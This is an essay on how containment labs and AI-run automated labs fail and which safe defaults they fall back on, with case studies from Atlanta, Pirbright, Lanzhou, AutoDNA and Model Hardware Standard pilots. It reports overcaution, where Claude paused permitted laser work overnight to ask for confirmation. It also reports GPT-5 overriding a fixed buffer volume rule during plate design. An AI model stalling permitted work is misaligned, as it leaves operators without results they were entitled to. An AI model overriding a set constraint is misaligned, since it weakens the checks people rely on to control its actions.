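The requirements amount to two defaults, in order of preference. The first is fail-operational, with a spare fan taking over, and the fallback is a sealed room with still air. Neither default covers the experiment in progress, which the people in the room have to deal with. The University of Utah's *Biological Safety Cabinet Failure Response Procedure* instructs workers to stop "as quickly and safely as possible" if a cabinet loses power, sounds an alarm or blows air outwards. They are expected to notice some of these signs by feel. A robot would need an airflow sensor in the cabinet and a way to stop without leaving an open vessel in still air.

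These rules do not bind every high-containment laboratory. According to its foreword, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* is advisory and "not intended to be a regulatory document". The Federal Select Agent Program can enforce its checklists, but only in laboratories that hold agents on its list, and GAO found BSL-3 laboratories that hold none.

### Atlanta, 2007: the breakers that shut out the generators

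On 8 June 2007, lightning struck in and around a new CDC building in Atlanta that housed BSL-4 laboratories. The building lost mains power and received none from CDC's backup generators, so the fans that kept the laboratories at negative pressure stopped. Batteries powered a few functions such as emergency lighting. GAO reports that staff took about an hour to restore power.

Some time before the storm, workers digging at a construction site next door had cut a buried cable that grounded the building's electrical system, and CDC's facility managers had not noticed. Grounding gives stray current a safe path into the earth. With the cable cut, the lightning tripped both of the building's main circuit breakers. The open breakers cut the building off from both the mains and the generators, which were in a central plant elsewhere on the campus. An operator tried to reset the breakers by hand,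 but a safety interlock held them open. Staff had to review the electrical system before they could close the breakers.

The breakers and the interlock worked as designed. They protect people and equipment from electrical faults, and their safe state is open, with no current flowing. But a containment room is safest with its fans running, so the default that made the wiring safe removed one of the room's barriers. The crew at Crosby faced the same conflict when they switched off the power in the flooded warehouses.

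In a public statement that July, CDC (2007) attributed the outage to a power surge that had tripped a circuit breaker, and said the outage had posed no threat to workers or the community. CDC did not mention the cut cable or the generators.

Accounts differ on whether anyone was using the laboratories. Tradeline's *CDC Power Outage Prompts Congressional Consideration of Biocontainment Security* (2007) says that BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories were in use, and dates the failure to 15 June. CDC officials told GAO that nobody had yet worked in the new BSL-4 laboratories and that they contained no live agents. GAO's version is more credible for the BSL-4 rooms, because the Federal Select Agent Program did not approve the laboratory for registration until October 2008. It is less clear what was happening elsewhere in the building, since CDC's statement referred to workers there.

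Two more incidents followed within 13 months. In January 2008, construction work damaged the building's grounding again. This time people saw it happen, but nobody repaired the cable until the next week. In July 2008, a bird flew into a transformer on the campus and cut the mains supply to buildings with BSL-3 laboratories. One of the backup generators failed, the failure spread to the rest of the backup system, and the fans stopped for about an hour. An outside investigation also found that the grounding of the building with CDC's older BSL-4 laboratories had been compromised in a similar way to the first building's.

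### Would the rooms have held?

CDC argued that its BSL-4 laboratories would have stayed contained, even with pathogens inside. It told GAO that when the fans stop, the laboratories go to "static pressure". Door gaskets and airtight walls, floors and ceilings seal the rooms, and the duct filters let practically no air through "for certain periods of time". CDC called the result an airtight box. It added that trained staff, safety cabinets and protective suits are separate layers of protection, so containment can hold if one layer fails.

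CDC's argument is strong in that a sealed room holds without power, as a train's hand brakes do. But CDC did not tell GAO how long the "certain periods" last. Its explanation also describes BSL-4 construction, yet CDC applied it to the bird strike too, which GAO says affected BSL-3 laboratories. The manual does not specify airtight doors for BSL-3.

GAO replied that CDC was "missing the point". It accepted that containment has several layers, and it softened a sentence in its draft about the "devastating consequences" of a power failure after the health department objected. But it complained that one layer had been broken for some time without anyone knowing. Containment can hold even when one layer has failed, so GAO wanted operators to test every layer separately and regularly. CDC introduced yearly tests of the grounding.

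CDC tested its backup generators every month, but could not give GAO records of a real emergency in which they had worked as designed. Some of CDC's engineers had questioned the design before the building went up. They preferred simple generators next to the laboratories to a central plant that also served other buildings and equipment, and worried that a complex system would have more ways to fail. CDC later assessed the whole campus and concluded that central generators were more reliable and cheaper. In GAO's earlier testimony to Congress, *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), some experts suggested that BSL-4 laboratories should have a backup for the backup, as nuclear power plants do.

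CDC supported its case by reporting that the campus's electrical system had been 99.9997 per cent reliable from 2000 to 2008, with about 10 hours of downtime in 78,840 hours. But that much downtime means the system was 99.987 per cent reliable. At 99.9997 per cent, the downtime would have been about 14 minutes.

GAO also found that no building codes had been written for high-containment laboratories, and it recommended national standards for their design and operation. The health department thought that sharing lessons might work better than setting standards that would not suit every laboratory. GAO disagreed, arguing that sharing lessons cannot guarantee a minimum standard.

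### Pirbright, 2007: a drain that was part of the containment

On 3 August 2007, two months after the Atlanta outage, foot-and-mouth disease appeared on a farm in Surrey, about 30 miles south-west of London. It is one of the most infectious livestock diseases, and a British epidemic in 2001 had cost taxpayers more than £3 billion, so the government moved fast. Within days, a second farm a few hundred yards away had the disease, and investigators reported a "strong probability" that the virus came from a site at nearby Pirbright, according to CIDRAP's *Lab leak likely caused UK foot-and-mouth outbreak* (2007). The government-funded Institute for Animal Health and a vaccine manufacturer, Merial, shared the site.

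The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, thought it likely that waste water containing live virus had entered the site's drains and leaked into the soil, its chief executive said in the HSE's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007). Heavy rain contributed. Contractors were digging on the site at the time, and their lorries probably carried contaminated soil past the first farm. According to a passage from the HSE's report quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2007), a partisan outlet, the soil was removed between 20 and 25 July, nine to 14 days before the disease was discovered.

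Merial treated its waste before discharging it, and the institute's plant gave all the waste a final treatment. The HSE could not be certain which of the two laboratories had released the virus, but thought it had probably entered the drains from Merial. Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007) explains that the HSE also found Merial had met its obligation to pre-treat the waste. The system allowed for some live virus to survive the first treatment because a second one followed. The pipe between them was therefore part of the containment, but the site treated it as an ordinary drain and maintained it badly.

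Investigators found cracked pipes, displaced joints, debris and tree roots. GAO's report describes the damage as long-term. Nobody on the site regularly tested the pipes, and the two organisations may have disagreed about who was responsible for maintaining a key pipe. No alarm could have warned them, because nothing monitored the drain for leaks.

By early September the authorities had killed hundreds of animals and restricted livestock movements, according to The Independent's *Government lab blamed for foot-and-mouth*. The newspaper also reported that an independent review by Professor Brian Spratt had condemned "complacent" inspection and record-keeping at Pirbright.

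The regulator amended or withdrew both organisations' licences, and work resumed in stages. By 2009, the institute could do diagnostic work and limited research, but no research with animals. Merial had all its licences back, with many more conditions. Engineers had relined the old drains and were finishing a new double-walled system. In the meantime, both organisations had to heat-treat laboratory waste before putting it into the drains. The local authority decided there was not enough evidence to prosecute either organisation. The government accepted a recommendation to move the regulation of animal pathogens from its agriculture department to the HSE. From April 2008, the HSE inspected laboratories on the department's behalf, but the department still issued the licences.

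### Fort Detrick, 2018 and 2019: a replacement that did not work

The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID), at Fort Detrick in Maryland, also treated its liquid waste twice. Laboratory workers disinfected it with chemicals, and a separate steam sterilisation plant then heated it before it went into the Monocacy River. In May 2018, during heavy rain, storage tanks at the plant failed. The first tanks to fail were indoors, and they flooded the basement with a mixture of waste water and rainwater, according to KFF Health News' *Did a Military Lab Spill Anthrax Into Public Waterways?*.

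The Army knew about trouble at the plant within days at most. E-mails released by USAMRIID (2018) show that on 18 May its staff were preparing a risk assessment for the plant's workers and expecting federal inspectors the following Monday. The public learned of it about two weeks later. Lavin (2018), in *Fort Detrick sterilization plant under repair after leak detected*, reported an Army statement that rain had apparently overfilled a tank and caused a leak in a concrete containment wall. The laboratories temporarily stopped work.

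The Army first discussed repairing the plant but permanently closed it in June 2018. Fort Detrick's *NEPA Documents* list May 2025 as the start of the project to dismantle it, and its *Steam Sterilization Plant Frequently Asked Questions* show the work continuing through fiscal year 2031.

After several months without work, the laboratories resumed with a new system that relied on chemicals alone. A USAMRIID spokeswoman said it required new equipment, procedures and working habits, according to Army Times' *The CDC shut down an Army lab* (2019). A central plant had heat-treated the waste regardless of what laboratory workers did, whereas chemical treatment works only if people choose and apply the disinfectant correctly each time. Maryland Matters, citing *The New York Times*, reported that federal inspectors found in June 2019 that staff were not following the new procedures consistently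 and that the new equipment had mechanical problems and leaks. ClearanceJobs' *Fort Detrick USAMRIID Biological Disease Research Lab Shutdown by CDC* (2019) adds that workers had not had regular recertification training.

CDC sent the institute a cease and desist letter on 18 July 2019, 14 months after the flood, and suspended its registration. The suspension halted all of the institute's research on the listed pathogens and toxins, and was to last until it had corrected the deficiencies. Military Times' *Senator asking questions about Army lab shutdown* (2019) reported that a US senator for Maryland complained that he had learned of the suspension from the press several weeks later.

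Officials said that nobody had found disease-causing material outside the laboratories, but their statement concerned the 2019 suspension and does not establish what the tanks had leaked the year before. The inspection still worked as it should, because it caught the failing system before anyone outside was known to have fallen ill. The Army had responded well to the flood by stopping the laboratories when they had nowhere safe to send their waste. The weakness was in restarting them with a substitute that was unproven in daily use.

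### Lanzhou, 2019: 28 days of untreated exhaust

A month after the suspension at Fort Detrick began, a much more harmful failure ended in Lanzhou, in north-western China. A plant belonging to the state-owned China Animal Husbandry Industry Company made a vaccine against brucellosis, a bacterial disease of livestock that people can also catch. It can cause fever and joint pain, and is sometimes severe. From 24 July to 20 August 2019, the plant used expired disinfectant, so it did not fully sterilise the waste gas from its fermentation tanks. Live bacteria escaped in the exhaust, and the prevailing wind carried them to the nearby Lanzhou Veterinary Research Institute, according to a report by the city's health commission summarised in Global Times' *10,528 residents test positive for brucellosis in Lanzhou*.

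More than 10,000 people lived within a kilometre of the plant, according to Caixin Global's *The Ongoing Brucellosis Mystery in Lanzhou* (2020). The first known cases were identified at the research institute in late November 2019, about three months after the faulty waste treatment ended. Wang's *Hundreds infected by bacteria in emissions* (2019) reported that on 26 December the authorities announced more than 200 infections and named the cause.

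The count kept rising for another year because the city kept testing. *6,620 brucella cases confirmed in NW China, compensation allocated*, from China Services Info, gives the count in early November 2020 as 6,620, after tests on 55,000 people, or 97.5 per cent of the population of the surrounding sub-district. By the end of the month, 10,528 of 68,571 people, about 15 per cent, had tested positive, according to *Brucellosis Outbreak in China, 2019*. Not all of them were ill, since the tests looked for antibodies, which show past exposure. The city said 1,604 people had received treatment. The company set aside 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) for compensation, less than 1,000 yuan for each person who tested positive.

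The plant shut down in December 2019 and did not restart. It was dismantled in October 2020, according to Latin Times' *Brucellosis Infects More Than 6,000 in Lanzhou, China*.

### Failures without an alarm

A power cut is hard to miss because the lights go out, the fans stop and the pressure gauges move. The other failures gave the people running the laboratories no such signals.

| Failure | How long it went undetected | What revealed it |
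|---|---|---|
| Loss of power to CDC's fans, 2007 | Not at all | The building went dark |
| CDC's cut grounding cable | Unknown, until the storm | The power failure it helped to cause |
| Pirbright's drains | A long time, probably years | Sick livestock |
| Fort Detrick's chemical treatment | Less than a year | A federal inspection |
| Lanzhou's exhaust treatment | About three months after it had ended | Infections at a nearby institute |

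A default that halts work only when an alarm sounds does not protect against a failure that triggers no alarm. An AI system running the Lanzhou vaccine plant, with instructions to halt whenever containment failed, would have kept running through all 28 days of the failure there, because every reading available to it could have been normal, including tank temperature, fan speed and disinfectant volume. It would have needed a measurement of whether the bacteria in the exhaust were dead. No simple sensor can measure that continuously, as a gauge measures pressure, and growing a sample to find out usually takes days.

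Regular testing limits how long a failure can go unnoticed. If a barrier fails at a random moment and the operator tests it every T days, the fault goes undetected for T/2 days on average and T at most, so yearly testing leaves an average of six months. A yearly test can also miss a temporary fault altogether. At Lanzhou, a yearly test of the exhaust on a random date would have had about a one in 13 chance of falling within those 28 days, whereas monthly testing would have had a better than nine in ten chance. ABSA International notes that BSL-4 laboratories inspect their essential containment and life-support systems every day, though an inspection helps only if it covers the part that has failed.

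Inspections can also miss accidents. In February 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University unknowingly caught brucellosis in a laboratory. Federal inspectors made a routine visit 13 days later and recorded 47 departures from the rules, but had no way of knowing about the infection. The worker's doctor first diagnosed flu, and the state's public health laboratory confirmed brucellosis 62 days after the exposure. The university did not report the infection for another year, until a watchdog group found it in documents released under a freedom of information law. GAO listed fear of punishment and embarrassment among the reasons laboratories fail to report accidents.

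Another approach is to treat waste as dangerous until there is evidence that it is safe. Pirbright's interim rule did this by keeping laboratory waste out of the drains until it had been heat-treated. As in a de-energise-to-trip circuit, a missing signal counts as a fault, so the waste stays where it is. The default then does not depend on someone noticing that treatment has failed, but it does depend on sound evidence. At Lanzhou, a record that a worker had added disinfectant would have satisfied a careless version of the rule, even though the disinfectant had expired. The expiry date is one of the few things in these cases that software could have checked easily.

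Holding waste back also takes space. At Fort Detrick, rain apparently filled a tank beyond its capacity, and the tank leaked. Keeping waste until a person approves its release is a safe default for an unattended laboratory only while the tanks have room. In case nobody comes, the laboratory has to stop producing waste well before they are full.

### What has to keep running

Stopping the experiments prevents new hazards, but existing ones remain in the building. The exhaust fans have to run, or the room has to seal itself. People in BSL-4 suits need their air supply until they are out, and the shower they take on leaving produces more waste water. Waste already in the pipes and tanks still needs treatment. Freezers full of stored pathogens have to stay cold, and alarms and emergency lights need power. Some locks also need power, although CDC said after its 2007 outage that most of its physical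 security did not rely on electricity. Whether locks need power matters because power cuts can be deliberate. In 2003, GAO reported on suspicious power cuts at a laboratory that studied foreign animal diseases.

An AI system that runs experiments in a high-containment laboratory must be able to stop its own work without shutting down power, ventilation or waste treatment. The simplest way to ensure this is to put those functions on separate controls that the AI system cannot reach, as many laboratories already do with ventilation interlocks.

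The order in which systems stop also matters. Fort Detrick stopped laboratory work in 2018 when the steam plant failed, much as a fan interlock shuts off the air supply when the exhaust fails. The Lanzhou plant kept making vaccine for four weeks after its exhaust treatment stopped working, because no device or routine check was set up to halt production when the treatment failed.

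## Laboratories that run overnight or by remote order: A-Lab, cloud laboratories and AutoDNA

The A-Lab in Berkeley, unlike the Lanzhou vaccine plant, stops work by itself when something goes wrong, if a machine can detect the fault. The University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory run it to find new inorganic materials, including battery materials. Robots mix powders in small crucibles, grind them in a wet slurry, bake them in ovens and examine the products with X-rays. An AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next experiments.

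Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that a run there halts if a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. The robots cannot always reset themselves, so after midnight a sleeping graduate student gets an e-mail and an alert on Slack, a workplace chat service. The student can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem.

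This default does not depend on anyone answering the alert. If the student sleeps through it, the laboratory stays halted until morning and loses only time. But the A-Lab works through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Sisson, so by that measure an eight-hour halt loses as much work as a researcher would do in 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. That puts pressure on the student to restart the robots before anyone understands the fault. Restarting remotely is also risky, because a colleague may have walked in to clear the jam by hand.

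### What a halted run leaves behind

Halting is a good default only if the materials can be left as they are, and most of the A-Lab's probably can. A dry powder in a crucible will usually be much the same in the morning. A slurry may settle or dry out, which spoils the sample but is unlikely to hurt anyone. A sample in an oven is harder to leave, because it will bake for hours longer than planned if the oven holds its temperature and cool too early if the oven switches off. In either case, the software needs a record of what happened, or it will choose the next experiment based on a misinterpreted result.

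The same default would have been useless for the peroxides at Crosby, which became more dangerous the longer they were left. It would also work poorly for many biological experiments, because cells keep growing and an enzyme keeps working until someone cools it or adds something to stop it. A laboratory that copies the A-Lab's rule therefore has to work out how long each material can safely be left at each step.

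The rule also assumes that a person can repair the fault from a distance. A camera can show a jammed rack but not whether a powder has absorbed moisture, and somebody has to come in to clean up a spill. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (Da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) raises a longer-term difficulty. It draws on *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people to watch for rare, serious failures while they lose the skills to deal with them. In a self-driving laboratory, young scientists may never learn how a pipette "feels" when something is off. The student whom the A-Lab wakes today has presumably done some of this work by hand, but a student in ten years may not have.

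### Cloud laboratories: the operator stays in charge

Customers of a cloud laboratory are always off site, so the operator's staff have to look after the equipment. Emerald Cloud Lab, a US company, has more than 200 models of instrument and operates 24 hours a day, 365 days a year, according to its *Transcend the LAB*. Its job advertisement, *Scientific Operations*, describes on-site staff who support the hardware and software so that experiments run on time.

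Emerald Cloud Lab's *ECL Terms of Service Agreement* (2023) gives the company "sole control" over running the laboratory. If a customer cannot be reached, the contract still treats an e-mailed notice as received when Emerald sends it, whereas a customer's e-mailed notice to Emerald takes effect one business day later. These are legal notices, and a customer may have quicker ways to cancel an experiment. Still, the difference fits an arrangement in which the operator has to act first, so losing contact with a customer matters much less than losing contact with the night staff.

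Emerald's software checks an order as the customer writes it. The company says in Drug Discovery Trends that the software suggests default values and flags problems that would prevent the method from running as stated. An Emerald representative told Lab Manager, in *This Lab Allows Scientists to Conduct Experiments Remotely at Any Time*, that once work begins, the system keeps checking for errors in the code, the execution of experiments and the calibration of instruments.

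Emerald's contract relies heavily on customers to be honest about whether their experiments are dangerous. Emerald is a BSL-2 facility, so customers may send or create only samples that such a laboratory can handle. They must describe their samples truthfully and promise that their experiments will not endanger anyone. If a sample contains a potentially hazardous substance that is new to the laboratory, Emerald certifies the customer's description of it before accepting the sample. The company may inspect any sample or experiment, refuse to run an experiment for any reason, and destroy or return material that it considers a safety or security risk.

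Carnegie Mellon University, which has its own cloud laboratory, sets a similar ceiling for the whole campus. Its *Biosafety Containment Laboratory Requirements* (2024) covers only BSL-1 and BSL-2 laboratories because the university has no others. Such a ceiling needs no sensor or alarm to limit the harm a failed default can do. But someone has to know what is in the tube, and an accident with a BSL-2 microbe can still make people ill.

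### What happens to an interrupted order

Emerald's contract is most specific about interruptions that the company itself imposes, such as suspensions over a safety concern or an unpaid bill. During a suspension, experiments waiting for an instrument do not start, but Emerald may let those already running finish. It keeps the customer's samples unless it has another reason under the contract to destroy them.

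Whatever its original purpose, Emerald's rule is a sensible default for an automated laboratory that has lost its supervisors, because it starts no new experiments and avoids abandoning a reaction halfway. It works because the laboratory records whether each experiment is waiting or running, and because a person can still stop a running experiment that is itself dangerous. An unattended system would need a rule for when to stop such an experiment.

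Customers have little protection if a machine breaks or the power fails. Emerald Cloud Lab does not guarantee that samples will survive, limits its liability to what the customer paid for the experiment, and accepts no liability for delays or failures caused by large power or telecommunications outages. A customer with an irreplaceable sample has good reason not to send all of it. If the contract ends and the customer never says what to do with the remaining samples, Emerald eventually treats them as abandoned and may destroy them.

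Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, says it set out in 2026 to move all its research services into its automated laboratory and stop using its traditional benches. Scientists can submit a protocol and receive a price and a feasibility report.

Emerald's contract allows only humans to use its laboratory, and forbids robots and scripts from accessing it repeatedly beyond its intended use without written permission. Ginkgo Cloud Lab publishes ordering instructions for AI agents, which can look up the available services, submit an order with the required details and receive a link to a payment page. Most of the listed services produce, purify or measure proteins, typically for $39 to $199 a sample. The set menu limits what an agent can order, though customers can also build a protocol from standard modules. The payment step may involve a person, but that person could pay without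 reviewing the experiment.

### GPT-5 designs 480 plates

Ginkgo's laboratory has also run a long series of experiments designed by an AI model. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to make a protein more cheaply. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, replaces living cells with the contents of broken-open bacteria, mixed with salts, sugars, other ingredients and DNA that encodes the protein. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, and robots dispensed them into plates with 384 wells and measured how much protein each well produced. Each plate tested 78 mixtures, four times each, alongside controls.

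| Round | Plates | Different mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no earlier results to work from |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | GPT-5 received the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | People began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | GPT-5 got internet access, analysis software and a rival group's paper; people improved the DNA and the extract |
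| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same approach as round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | People's written criteria helped to select the designs |

The six rounds took six months. The mixtures in the table add up to 28,008, but Smith and colleagues give a total of 29,527 for the same 480 plates. They report more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures for the whole project.

The cheapest mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the previous best of $698, set by Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University. It also yielded 27 per cent more protein per litre. Jewett called the new result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The improvement cannot all be credited to GPT-5, because the largest changes to its tools, its information and the biological ingredients were all made in round 3. The result also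 may not carry over to every protein. When the team tried one of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins, six appeared in amounts large enough to see with a standard laboratory test.

People still loaded and unloaded the machines, prepared the ingredients, bought new ones, and made the bacterial extract. They diluted some solutions so that the robots could dispense them accurately, and tested by hand which solutions formed solid particles. They also wrote every protocol that the machines followed, so GPT-5 could specify what went into a plate but could not instruct a centrifuge.

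Before each plate ran, a program checked its layout, controls, number of repeats, ingredients and their volumes against human-written rules. Enough designs failed that the team requested twice as many as it needed.

Two flawed plates out of 480 got through. In one, GPT-5 tried to override a fixed volume of buffer to make room for other ingredients, which overfilled the wells. The team then added a rule against such overrides. In the other, GPT-5 made a mistake in converting units, and every well received only glucose and ribose. The error rate was low, and the only loss was some time and materials. But the laboratory carried out both designs and people found the errors afterwards, since a robot can dispense the wrong mixture without any mechanical fault.

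The project also left some reactions incubating in the machines for up to 30 hours, instead of the planned 20, when the laboratory was busy. This was harmless, though it could have made the results misleading. From round 3 on, the team gave GPT-5 the actual incubation times so that it could account for the delays.

### AutoDNA

Wu and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have given AI agents more of the work in their laboratory, AutoDNA, which they described in *Nature* in November 2026. A user makes a request in ordinary language, and several specialised agents search the literature, choose ingredients, design the experiment, write the code that operates the instruments and analyse the results. In *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, a *China Science Daily* report, 江庆龄 (2026) explains that the system also checks programs, tracks the state of each instrument and schedules shared equipment. In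 one demonstration, AutoDNA used 11,382 hardware operations to store digital data in DNA and read it back correctly.

Over so many operations, even very reliable equipment will sometimes need help. Suppose each operation had a one in 10,000 chance of a fault that only a person could fix, independently of the others. The chance of completing all 11,382 without help would be about 32 per cent (0.9999^11,382). To finish nine runs out of ten unaided, the equipment could fail only about once in 108,000 operations. These rates are illustrative, but a few of AutoDNA's equipment failures did require human help, according to Turner (2026), *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*. People also built and configured the laboratory, prepared ingredients, restocked supplies and interpreted some of the results.

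AutoDNA tests the agents' code in a simulation before the instruments run it. Turner gives the example of code that takes a measurement before the sample is in the instrument, a mistake a simulation might catch. Safe-SDL proposes a more formal version of these checks. A simulation models only what its builders included, so it can catch steps in the wrong order more easily than a worn seal or a mislabelled bottle.

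Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist, doubted that people supervise AutoDNA closely enough. Turner quotes him telling *Nature*'s Heidi Ledford that whoever sets up an experiment is then "not in the loop" and cannot keep track of it. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, including steps that a person must explicitly authorise and the ability to monitor and pause experiments in progress.

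Chen's two safeguards have opposite defaults when nobody is there. An experiment that needs authorisation does not start if the supervisor is asleep, as in a de-energise-to-trip design, but a running experiment continues unless someone presses the pause button. Pausing also has to be safe. AutoDNA's demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, without cells or animals, so an ill-timed pause would probably ruin a sample. With a growing culture of a dangerous microbe, somebody would have to decide in advance what pausing should involve.

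Lucks is right that a person who cannot follow an experiment cannot supervise it. But watching 11,382 operations would not help much, for the reasons Bainbridge gave in 1983. Human attention is more useful for a few decisions, such as whether to begin the experiment, allow a new material or restart after a fault. The Ginkgo project worked somewhat like this, perhaps by accident. GPT-5 could vary the mixtures within limits that people had set, but a person had to get any new ingredient it requested.

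### Safe operation and harmful purposes

James Zou, who wrote a commentary accompanying the AutoDNA paper, objected that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity". Operational safety concerns whether an experiment runs as planned, without damaging the equipment or hurting anyone nearby, while biosecurity concerns whether anyone should be doing the experiment, and for whom. Zou called for laboratories to screen experiments before running them, especially as more people gain access to automated laboratories.

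A stop default cannot catch a harmful plan, because it halts a run only when events differ from the plan. The samples can arrive, the temperatures can be correct, the fans can draw air inwards and the watchdog can receive its heartbeat on time while the run makes a dangerous product and logs no errors. If a rack jammed halfway through, the system would call a technician, who might clear the jam and unknowingly help to finish the work.

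Many innocent errors also leave a clean log. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, gradual drift, contamination and sample mix-ups among the problems of automating biology. In 2023 the A-Lab's scientists reported making 41 new compounds in under three weeks. According to da Silva and colleagues, outside chemists reanalysed the data and found that none of the compounds was new. *Nature* later published a correction. The robots had done their work, and the mistake was in interpreting the products.

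Screening happens before the run and checks the request rather than the machinery. It is most established among companies that make DNA to order, many of which check both the sequence and the customer. According to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from EBRC, a US consortium of engineering biologists, companies following government guidance or an industry protocol probably made most of the world's synthetic DNA, but a "nontrivial amount" came from companies with inadequate screening or none. Voluntary screening is limited in this way in any industry, because a refused customer can try elsewhere. Automated laboratories that accept outside orders could have the same problem.

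The customer's identity matters because the same experiment can serve a vaccine developer or someone planning harm. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had disrupted five cases of people using its models in ways that could have supported biological weapons development. The company acknowledged that intent is hard to determine, particularly when capable users hide their motives, and concluded that access to such material requires evidence about the user's account and institution. A cloud laboratory can get that evidence more easily than a chatbot company because it has a contract with the customer and often a shipping address. This is harder when an AI agent places the order, because the laboratory then needs to know which person or institution the agent is acting for.

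Reviewers also need to see the whole experiment. Gault (2026) argues in *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener*, a proof of concept from a hackathon, that oversight is harder when it concentrates on single steps or ingredients. The prototype therefore assembles an order into one workflow before applying its rules. The project is small and provides only weak evidence that such software works, but the argument is sound because ordinary steps can add up to a hazard that no single step reveals.

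Turner recommends combining screening with access controls and records of who authorised each experiment. He also wants evaluators to test the complete system, including whether its screening recognises prohibited experiments, using agents that can take actions as well as write text. For this he points to work at RAND, a US research organisation that published reports in 2026 on using software barriers to restrict agents' access to biological tools and on interpreting tests of what agents can do in biology.

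Screening also produces errors, and in an unattended laboratory they tend to occur when nobody is available to resolve them. If one order in 10,000 were harmful, and a screening program caught it but also flagged 1 per cent of the harmless ones, reviewers would see about 100 harmless orders for every harmful one. At 15 minutes each, finding the harmful order would take about 25 hours, and staff who almost always find nothing may start approving orders without reading them. Verifying customers and offering a menu of pre-approved experiments can reduce the number of flags, but the laboratory must then trust the verification and the menu.

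Before a flagged order starts, nothing is being heated or grown for it, so holding it until a person has looked is about as safe as a default can be. This is harder to arrange in a self-driving laboratory, where the software may choose a new experiment at 3 am while the products of the last one are still in the incubator. Screening the original request would not cover that choice, so the laboratory has to screen each new experiment as the software proposes it, or confine the software to a range that people have already approved. If a proposal falls outside the range, the software may have to wait overnight for an answer, and the material in the incubator has to tolerate the delay.

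## Claude operating instruments: the Model Hardware Standard pilots of 2026

In 2026 the quantum-computing company QuEra let Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, work on a laser overnight. Claude often stopped to ask for confirmation before actions it judged even slightly risky, so some experiments stayed paused until morning, according to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, an article that summarises the case studies of QuEra and other early users.

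QuEra was testing the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a specification that lets AI agents operate laboratory and factory equipment. Anthropic developed MHS with the HHMI Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia, and opened it as a "research preview" on 27 August 2026 to laboratories and manufacturers that apply for access. A few organisations had already tried it, and several described both problems and successes. When an experiment went wrong, their systems variously waited for a person, tried again, kept the material stable or ran a fixed program without the AI.

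### What the standard adds to a driver

Most laboratory instruments have their own programming interface, and specialists typically need weeks or months to connect several of them. Anthropic says the Model Hardware Standard reduces this to hours or minutes by giving every device the same kind of driver. The driver offers two basic commands, "read" (for example, get the temperature) and "write" (set the temperature).

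An MHS driver also holds information that an agent could not work out from code alone, such as the weight of a robot arm. Users write this information in ordinary language or supply it by answering an agent's questions about their equipment. The driver then generates a reference file listing what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. An agent that has never used the device can learn to operate it from this file.

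Agents can send commands one at a time or chain them into a program that the devices carry out without the agent reasoning about each step. Programs suit long runs and fast operations, but they need their own rules for stopping in case the agent loses its connection.

Laboratories already had ways to connect instruments, including SiLA 2, an open standard from 2018. In noze's view, MHS differs because its device descriptions are meant for an AI model to read and include physical constraints and safety limits. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a post on the elmerdata.ai blog, reports that a group with a rival protocol makes a similar complaint, that SiLA 2 cannot express safety limits for each thing an instrument does. The post also warns that a "read" command can do harm, since taking a measurement can use up material or expose a specimen.

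Anthropic plans to make the standard open source after the preview. On 29 August, noze found no official copy of the specification, and on 20 November Anthropic's announcement still described publication as a future step. Until the specification is published, outsiders have to rely on what Anthropic and its partners say about how the limits work.

### Where the limits act

QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) explains that MHS enforces each device's bounds, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the AI model. For example, Virginie Ruetten, a scientist at Janelia who uses MHS to run a microscope, says that an agent cannot accidentally turn the laser up so far that it bleaches the sample.

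A limit in the agent's instructions works only while the model obeys it, so it offers weaker protection than an independent limit, which still works when the model misunderstands its instructions. In *I gave Claude a laser*, an experimental physicist connected Claude to a small laser, a power supply and a light meter, and tested, among other things, whether it followed safety constraints written in the prompt.

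It is less clear whether the MHS limits are in the driver's code or in the instrument's firmware or wiring, where they would still apply if the driver's computer crashed. Strands Agents' *Robots working together*, from a project that connects agents to robots and is adding support for MHS, says that agents operate within the declared limits "by default", which may mean that someone can change them. It also says that Anthropic and Janelia are still validating the safety design. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* points out that a file that limits a robot arm's speed may count as a regulated safety component in Europe.

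The limits also depend on the person who supplies them, and the driver cannot detect a constraint that person forgot. Manufacturers may be better placed than users to write the limits for a single device. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic is working with many manufacturers on products that come with MHS already installed. But a manufacturer does not know what else is on the bench, and two devices can collide even when each stays within its own limits.

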